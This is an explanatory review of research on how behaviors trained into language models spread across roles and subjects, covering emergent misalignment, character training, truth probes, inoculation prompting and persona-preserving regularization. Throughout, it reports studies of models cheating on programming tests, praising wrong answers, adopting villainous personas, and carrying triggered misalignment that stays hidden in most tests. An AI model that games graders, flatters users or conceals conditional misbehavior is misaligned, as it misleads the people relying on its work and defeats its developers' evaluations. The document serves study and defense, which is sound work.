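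The persona account has the opposite weakness. It can explain why training on unrequested security flaws makes a model malicious, but it needs further assumptions to explain why rewriting bad advice as code halves the effect. The two accounts are compatible if training strengthens a harmful persona that some situations bring out more readily than others. Emergent misalignment would then resemble both kinds of spillover we distinguished in people. The harm reaches subjects unrelated to the training, as in broad spillover, but it is strongest where cues familiar from training are present, as in cue-based spillover.

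### Does good conduct spread too?

If training on harmful acts makes the assistant more like a harmful character, training on good acts should make it more like a good one. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with conversations designed to call for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. They then compared the model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

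The model with the extra training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and beneficial behavior, and its scores across all 53 were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacking in impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The conversations themselves weren't responsible for these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the multi-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement.

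This is good evidence that desirable conduct can spread, but it isn't quite the reverse of Betley's experiment, which trained a model in one specific act, writing flawed code. The health conversations rewarded several kinds of good conduct. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis may need little change of character to admit uncertainty about a program. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It started with a model trained only to be helpful. Fine-tuning the model to behave safely in just two areas, harassment and illegal activity, also made it safer in areas that the researchers had removed from the training data.

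Some of the improvement in Jagadeesh's model came from caution. The model refused 23.9 percent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests both models answered. It also did better on 14 of the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. Those tests matter because a model may behave well only when a prompt looks like a test.

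Jagadeesh and colleagues also examined whether models that do well on one alignment test do well on others. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but lower than the 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between tests of children's honesty. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the alignment tests cover many things besides honesty. Still, a model that rarely deceives users may be no better than average at resisting reward hacking, even if training can improve both at once.

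A model's good behavior doesn't always survive later training on bad examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data made it better behaved. But when they fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, it became about as misaligned as models without that pretraining.

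Jagadeesh's model held up better. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no training by reward, so ordinary training by reward might have offered similar protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded their model's behavior, whereas Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI systems that their model was trained on. Rewarded behavior may be harder to undo, but the teams also used different models and tests.

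## Does giving a model a role by prompt differ from training it into the role?

Prompting and fine-tuning give a model a role by different means, but knowing which one a company used doesn't tell us how much else in the model the role changes. Some fine-tuned models play a character fluently while their activations still represent the character's false beliefs as false. Other models give harmful answers to unrelated questions after only eight bad examples in a prompt.

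### Changing the input and changing the weights

Lee, Sabran and Saxe explain that a model learns from a prompt through its activations, whereas fine-tuning updates its weights. The prompt may describe the model as a debt collector or contain sample conversations for it to follow.

A prompted role therefore can't outlast its context. But while the prompt is there, nothing in this mechanism limits the role to debts, so a user who asks the debt collector for a recipe may get one written in a menacing tone.

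The effects of fine-tuning carry over to new conversations, but the trained behavior may appear in only some of them. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model that adopted the malevolent goals of the robot in the first Terminator film when told the year was 1984, although it had been fine-tuned to do the opposite. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), trained behaviors extend beyond their training context to varying degrees.

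### Training a character

Developers use character training to give an assistant lasting traits, such as curiosity. AI companies have not published their methods in full, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version, described in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small open models to have 11 different characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. For each character, they:

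1. wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as that the assistant enjoys gentle teasing;
2. had a second model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, and fine-tuned the first model to prefer those answers to its own;
3. had the first model write 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and fine-tuned it on them.

Maiya and colleagues then tried to break the role by telling the models to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A separate program judged which of the 11 characters each answer resembled. Models with only a system prompt often sounded like a generic assistant again, while the models with character training stayed in character most reliably on average.

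The training also affected traits that the constitutions didn't mention. When the models had to choose which of two traits to display, those trained to be loving tended to avoid arrogance. The three models' preferences among about 150 traits correlated at 0.44 on average before this training and 0.87 afterward.

Character training evidently changes how a model behaves when it is told to be itself. But these tests mostly measured the model's manner, and a model can stay sarcastic under pressure without representing anything about the world differently.

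### What the model treats as true

In June 2026, Sturgeon, Africa and Black looked for a deeper change in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used a probe, which is a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. To build it, they recorded the activations at the end of 800 true statements and 800 false ones. The probe multiplies each activation (a₁, a₂ and so on) by a number and adds up the results:

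score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The researchers fitted the numbers w and b so that true statements scored high and false ones low. They could then score statements the probe had never seen. For most comparisons, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1.

The experiment covered 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, it used 120 falsehoods the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. Because both sets are false, a difference between their scores can't come from the model treating all falsehoods as truer.

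Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these characters in four ways:

- a detailed system prompt;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, which never named the character;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice;
- Maiya's method of character training.

Both kinds of fine-tuned model also had the system prompt during testing, so the study compares a prompt alone with a prompt plus training. For contrast, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment.

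Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100 percent of the time with the system prompt and 98 percent of the time after fine-tuning on answers. With 32 biographical facts, it did so only 50 percent of the time, partly because it never adopted some of the more obscure characters.

The table shows how Llama's treatment of false claims changed. The first two rows cover claims the character would have believed. To test the model's commitment to a claim, the researchers started a conversation in which the model asserted it, then either objected that many experts disagree or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

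| Llama 3.3 70B after | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers produced fluent role-play but hardly changed what the model represented as true. When challenged, the model often withdrew a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. It didn't give in to every objection, as it stood by 65 percent of true claims that the character would also have accepted. Models given only a prompt stood by the character's false beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned model did.

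The prompted roles had some effect on the activations. They lowered the scores of most statements, but lowered them less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. In Llama, the two changes differed by 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with 32 facts, 0.93 after fine-tuning on answers and 0.56 after character training. These figures are in the probe's original units, so we can't compare them with those in the table. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the effect as a small, selective shift, since the two sets of falsehoods still had similar scores.

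Character training changed the model more deeply than prompting did, at least in its conduct. It also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

Emergent misalignment produced the largest shift, and the shift extended to subjects far from medicine. Scores rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. More training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 examples of either bad medical advice or answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The model trained on bad advice maintained 46 percent of its false claims, compared with 3 percent for the model trained on Lovelace's voice.

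However, the table makes emergent misalignment look more distinctive than it was. The 0.28 averages only the two kinds of statement that shifted most. Across all 13 kinds, the average shift was about 0.11, close to the figure for character training. The misaligned model also maintained false claims about neutral subjects, so some of its commitment may have been a general tendency to maintain its claims.

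A model that plays Darwin while its activations mark the aether as false somewhat resembles a person with role distance, like the trial lawyer who laughs over lunch about how fierce she was in court. Both perform the part without fully adopting the beliefs or attitudes that go with it. But people use role distance to show others that they are more than their role, whereas the model's answers may give no sign of detachment until someone challenges it. The lawyer also has a view of herself that lets her see her fierceness as a performance. A low truth score for the aether shows only that playing Darwin hasn't changed how the model represents that claim, not that the model has a similar view of itself.

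### What a probe can miss

A probe detects whatever separates the true statements from the false ones used to build it, which might be something that usually accompanies truth, such as how plausible a statement is or how often people write it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is especially relevant here because beliefs that were once widespread tend to be more plausible than ordinary falsehoods.

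Some evidence suggests that the scores matter. Models fine-tuned on in-character answers maintained about 27 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation above average and 7 percent of those that scored one standard deviation below. But the misaligned model showed no such relationship among statements of the same kind.

The result also depends on the probe. Fine-tuning can change which pattern of activations corresponds to truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues built a new probe for each fine-tuned model. In Qwen, character training favored the characters' beliefs more than fine-tuning on answers did when measured with the new probes (0.09 compared with 0.05), but less when measured with the original model's probe (0.05 compared with 0.09). The models' behavior is therefore stronger evidence than the probe results that character training goes deeper than ordinary fine-tuning.

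Lampinen, Li and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They built a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, then gave the model existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one it discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but its scores reversed for questions about the subject of each conversation, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

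When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side it was playing. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the scores followed the model's current role rather than a change in its knowledge or beliefs.

Lampinen's results don't necessarily contradict Sturgeon's, because Lampinen's conversations were about the subjects tested, whereas a prompt that describes Darwin's life need not mention the aether. But they do make a large shift in a truth score harder to interpret. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. If role-play alone can reverse a truth score, the misaligned model may just be playing a villain more thoroughly than other models play Darwin.

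### Broad misconduct from examples in a prompt

Emergent misalignment can also occur without any change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in a prompt and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 other questions. When the examples appeared as an assistant's answers to users, the model gave misaligned answers 30.6 percent of the time after the financial examples and 32.3 percent after the sports ones. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were below 1 percent.

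Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical danger, but the rates were almost as high on 35 questions unrelated to either. In one case, someone felt isolated after moving abroad, and Gemini told them to cut off their existing social support.

The bad advice had this effect only when the prompt cued the model to continue it. In one test, Liu and colleagues presented the financial advice as documents but told Gemini to continue in the same style, and 68 percent of its answers were misaligned. With safe documents, the same instruction produced none. This fits the persona account of emergent misalignment, since an assistant's own answers are evidence of its character in a way that documents it consults are not. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern.

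The effect was weaker or absent in many models. In Grok 4.1, the two ways of presenting the financial advice produced a difference of 10.9 percentage points. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. A system prompt that labeled the bad advice as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's rate of misaligned answers to zero, in tests where instructions to imitate the advice had produced rates of 40 to 56 percent.

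The examples don't have to be harmful. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, written as answers to questions (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). After about ten of these, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell only to about 74.

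Berczi and colleagues propose that prompts and fine-tuning affect a model's persona on the same scale:

log odds of a persona = starting log odds + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt

If so, a prompt should be able to cancel fine-tuning, but this should get harder as training continues. Suppose that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a persona by 1,000 and that each contrary example in the prompt halves them. Ten examples would then cancel the training, because halving ten times divides the odds by 1,024. If further training raised the multiplier to a million, ten examples would still leave the odds almost 1,000 times higher than before training.

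Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler and then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. These answers restored 68 percent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five.

However, prompts can't yet do everything that training can. Fine-tuning on archaic bird names has made models answer as though they lived in the nineteenth century, but Berczi and colleagues found that up to 90 such examples in a prompt produced essentially no change of persona. They suggest that examples in a prompt work only when they point to a character the model knows well from pretraining, as facts about Hitler do.

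## What decides whether behavior trained in one role spreads to others?

An October 2026 study of 120 small, fine-tuned language models mainly found that a behavior learned in one role is more likely to spread to others if that role resembles the model's default persona. Spread also depends on the behavior itself and on what developers do with a model's outputs, as OpenAI discovered when ChatGPT began to talk about goblins.

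### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff checked the model's verbal habits and found its use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent since the launch. The increase seemed harmless until GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins and similar creatures even more often.

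Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from one role, a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff examined, this reward gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same task.

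OpenAI gave that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblin mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Mentions could still have been much rarer without the prompt. For example, if they rose from 1 to 4 percent of responses with it, they might have risen from 0.01 to 0.04 percent without it. We would expect this pattern if training and the prompt each added separately to the log odds of a goblin mention, as Berczi and colleagues propose for personas.

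The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses that it or an earlier model wrote. If some of the rewarded responses mention goblins and developers reuse them as training examples, the model's next batch of responses will mention goblins more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

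OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI used its coding tool's system prompt to tell the model to avoid goblins. OpenAI convincingly explains where the habit began, but it reports no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the spread came directly from that reward and how much from reused responses.

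### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, offers a more general explanation. It proposes that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training in a role close to the default changes the default persona, so the behavior spreads, while training in a more distant role mostly changes the local persona. This resembles Wood and Roberts' hierarchy of general and role identities in people.

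To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to do one of four things: mention goblins, reason briefly, praise users' answers to math problems, or cheat on programming tests, a form of reward hacking. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Others told the model to be an angel, a merchant or an echo of extinct societies.

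They then tested each model under its own training prompt and under the others, leaving out any that requested the behavior, and calculated its narrowness:

narrowness = rate in the training context − average rate in other contexts

For example, Qwen learned to mention goblins under a helpful-assistant prompt. It mentioned them in 56.0 percent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 percent under other prompts. The difference, called narrowness, was 16.6 percentage points. When it learned to cheat on programming tests under the same prompt, its narrowness was −0.5 points, so the cheating wasn't confined to that prompt at all.

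A behavior's narrowness score can be low even when the behavior hasn't spread widely. If a model mentions goblins in 4 percent of responses in its training role and 0.04 percent elsewhere, its narrowness is only about 4 points, even though goblins are 100 times as common in the role. Narrowness is most informative when the model has learned the behavior well.

The researchers also measured how far each role was from the default persona before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with the role's prompt and again with no added system prompt, averaged the activations in each case, and compared the two averages. The further a role was from the default, the more narrowly the behavior tended to spread. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a correlation with similarity.)

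These correlations were strong but varied between behaviors, so Zhao and colleagues say that distance can help predict which of several roles will best confine a behavior, but not how far the behavior will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts, and a role that develops over a long conversation might work differently. We also don't know whether the result holds in models as large as those behind ChatGPT.

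The researchers also got a different result with goblins than OpenAI did. When they trained goblins into the role of "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", which is how OpenAI's Nerdy prompt began, the goblins hardly spread (a narrowness of 61.9). The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because ChatGPT's goblins were also concentrated in the Nerdy role, and even a very low rate elsewhere produces many goblins in a product with so many users. OpenAI also trained by reward and reused the model's responses, whereas the researchers fine-tuned on a fixed set of examples.

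### Moving a role toward the default

A correlation can't show that distance itself matters, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance. They fine-tuned a model playing the nerdy mentor to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would have with no system prompt. This brought the role much closer to the default persona. They then taught the model a new behavior in that role and measured how far it spread.

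| Behavior learned as the nerdy mentor | Narrowness without the first step | Narrowness after moving the role toward the default |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Praising users' math answers | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

They did the same with two other roles, and narrowness fell in all nine combinations of role and behavior. Moving the nerdy mentor toward other characters, such as an angel or an amnesiac, usually had a weaker effect.

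Some of the decline may come from additional fine-tuning of any kind. When the researchers instead trained the model to respond as an amnesiac while it was playing an echo, the nerdy mentor stayed about as far from the default as before. But the narrowness of praise learned in the mentor role still fell from 26.0 to 16.9.

The result can also be explained more simply, without a hierarchy of personas. A model that has learned to respond to the mentor prompt as though it weren't there has learned to ignore that prompt, so whatever it learns next under the prompt will also appear without it. We still learn that a role can confine a behavior only if the model treats the role as different from its usual situation.

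Ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt. Praise that the model later learned in other roles then spread more widely, and the average narrowness of the praise fell from 20.7 to 7.4. Companies usually train their models in several stages, so a role that would confine a behavior in a fresh model may not confine it in one with a long training history.

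Some evidence from the models' activations supports the idea of a shared part. The researchers replaced some of a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, either at the system prompt or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every context. Behaviors that had stayed narrow depended more on the activations at the system prompt, while behaviors that had spread depended more on those at the marker.

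### Preserving the default persona

If behavior spreads because training changes the default persona, protecting that persona should confine it. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, so that training minimizes

error on the examples in the role + change in the model's default responses

To calculate the second part, they compare the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to possible responses when there is no system prompt. The table shows results for models that learned a behavior as a helpful assistant, with and without the penalty.

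| Model and behavior | Penalty | Rate in the training role | Rate in other roles | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | No | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Qwen, goblins | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Qwen, cheating on tests | No | 69.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen, cheating on tests | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% | 63.5 |
| Llama, goblins | No | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
| Llama, goblins | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% | 57.9 |
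| Llama, cheating on tests | No | 87.9% | 87.1% | 0.8 |
| Llama, cheating on tests | Yes | 86.7% | 24.5% | 62.2 |

The models learned the behavior about as well as before, but mostly kept it to the training role. The penalty covered only responses without a system prompt, yet the behavior also became rarer when the models played a detective or a journalist. This is perhaps the best evidence for the hierarchy, because if each role were entirely separate, a penalty on the default persona shouldn't have affected these other roles.

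Confining a behavior to one context doesn't remove it from the model. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, with a trigger such as an arbitrary code or a future date in the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model was often misaligned even when the trigger was absent. With the penalty, 59.5 to 68.8 percent of answers were misaligned when the trigger was present and less than 5 percent when it was absent. That result would suit a developer who wanted to keep goblins in the Nerdy personality, but it would worry one concerned about malicious behavior, because the model would look safe in most tests.

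### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the bad training examples unchanged but add a prompt that requests the bad behavior, then remove the prompt after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers normally picks up both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 afterward answered in English, but still often in capitals.

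They suggest that the prompt works by making the behavior less surprising. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each example pushes a model toward a response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model would already respond that way. If a model uses Spanish 1 percent of the time by default, the push toward Spanish is 0.99. If it uses Spanish 95 percent of the time when told to, the push is 0.05, so training changes the model much less. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

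Tan and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Prompts that didn't describe the unwanted behavior failed to prevent it. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples, including insecure code, with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models rarely gave misaligned answers afterward, though they still wrote insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result in three models with 6.9 billion weights. Their rates of misaligned answers fell from around 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

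Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to reduce the trained behavior itself. A model fine-tuned entirely on programs that cheated on tests wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning if its training prompts had asked for cheating. Prompts that produced more of the bad behavior before training were generally better at preventing it when used in training. But small differences in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

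### Inoculation when models learn by reward

Tan and Wichers tested only fine-tuning on examples. Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation while training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader had a flaw that let the model write its own test and pass automatically. Their inoculation was a training prompt that described the flaw and encouraged the model to exploit it. In the table, accuracy is the share of problems the model solved when told it was an expert programmer.

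| Training by reward | Accuracy | Cheated with no system prompt | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 45.4% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| With inoculation | 39.1% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| With a general penalty for changing | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |

Inoculation reduced cheating by less than half and lost most of the gain in accuracy. Its results also varied widely between training runs. Persona-preserving regularization did much better, but this time it almost eliminated cheating in the training role too, rather than confining it to that role. The researchers suggest that, under the penalty, the model cheated too rarely to learn that cheating was rewarded.

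This experiment tested one small model, one flaw and one inoculation prompt, so it doesn't show that inoculation fails whenever models learn by reward. MacDiarmid's team reduced other misconduct by inoculating models that were learning by reward, but whether the cheating itself continues is a separate question. The advantage in accuracy is also uncertain, since the gain from 38.0 to 44.2 percent is about nine of the 150 test problems.

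Inoculation may not be enough to fix sycophancy even when it stops a model from praising wrong answers, because the model also has to correct them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely made those corrections.

### Cues that bring the behavior back

Inoculation may work partly by confining a behavior to the training prompt, rather than by preventing the model from learning it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that any fixed prompt can do this, even an arbitrary one, because a model that always sees the same sentence during training may learn to show the behavior only when that sentence is present. They could not determine how much of inoculation's apparent success this explains, because the answer depended heavily on the setup.

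In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show how easily such a behavior can return. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Both the training questions and the tests asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models said they were Hitler 31 percent of the time. Most inoculated models almost never said this without a system prompt, but they did nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. Some also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", apparently because the wording was similar. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise reports that misconduct often returned even when a prompt negated the original cue.

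The same problem affects models trained on insecure code for a security course. These models had seemed mostly free of broad misalignment in Betley's tests. When Dubiński and colleagues presented unrelated questions as class material, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with close to zero for the ordinary versions of the questions. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

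Mixing good examples with bad ones can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. The ordinary conversations had apparently taught the model how to behave in conversation without changing how it had learned to behave in contexts that resembled code. Testing the model only on everyday questions would miss this cue-based spillover.

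Developers can reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers instead of another model's, only the exact inoculation prompt brought out misalignment, and it did so about half as often (11.6 percent compared with 21.6 percent). *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted behavior and using ordinary prompts for the rest. This reduced both leakage into other contexts and emergent misalignment. But leakage rose substantially when bad examples ended up among the ordinary ones, so developers have to know which examples are bad, which OpenAI didn't know in the case of its goblins until they had spread.

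### Some behaviors spread more than others

The same role can confine one behavior more than another. Zhao and colleagues report average results for three behaviors that models learned in the same three roles. Goblins appeared in 63.8 percent of responses in the training role and 0.4 percent elsewhere. The figures were 78.0 and 27.0 percent for cheating on tests, and 67.1 and 46.1 percent for agreeing with wrong answers. Some of the agreement elsewhere may predate the training, since models are often sycophantic without it.

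Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar difference when they looked at spread between subjects rather than roles. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and tested them in others. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the results then fell close to a straight line:

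position in the other subject = α + β × position in the training subject

The slope β measures how quickly the behavior spreads as the model learns it. Models from different companies mostly followed the same line. Changing the length or speed of training moved a model along the line but hardly changed the slope, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

The slope for unsafe advice did depend on which part of the model Mukherjee and colleagues trained. A model processes text through a series of layers. When they trained only the first three on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repair advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose 10 percent of a model's home repair advice is unsafe when half of its medical advice is. If the unsafe share of medical advice rises to 84 percent, the unsafe share of home repair advice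 will rise to about 26 percent with the steeper slope but only 18 percent with the shallower one.

Restricting training to the last layers made no such difference to sycophancy. Whichever layers the researchers trained, models were about as sycophantic in new subjects as in the subject used for training.
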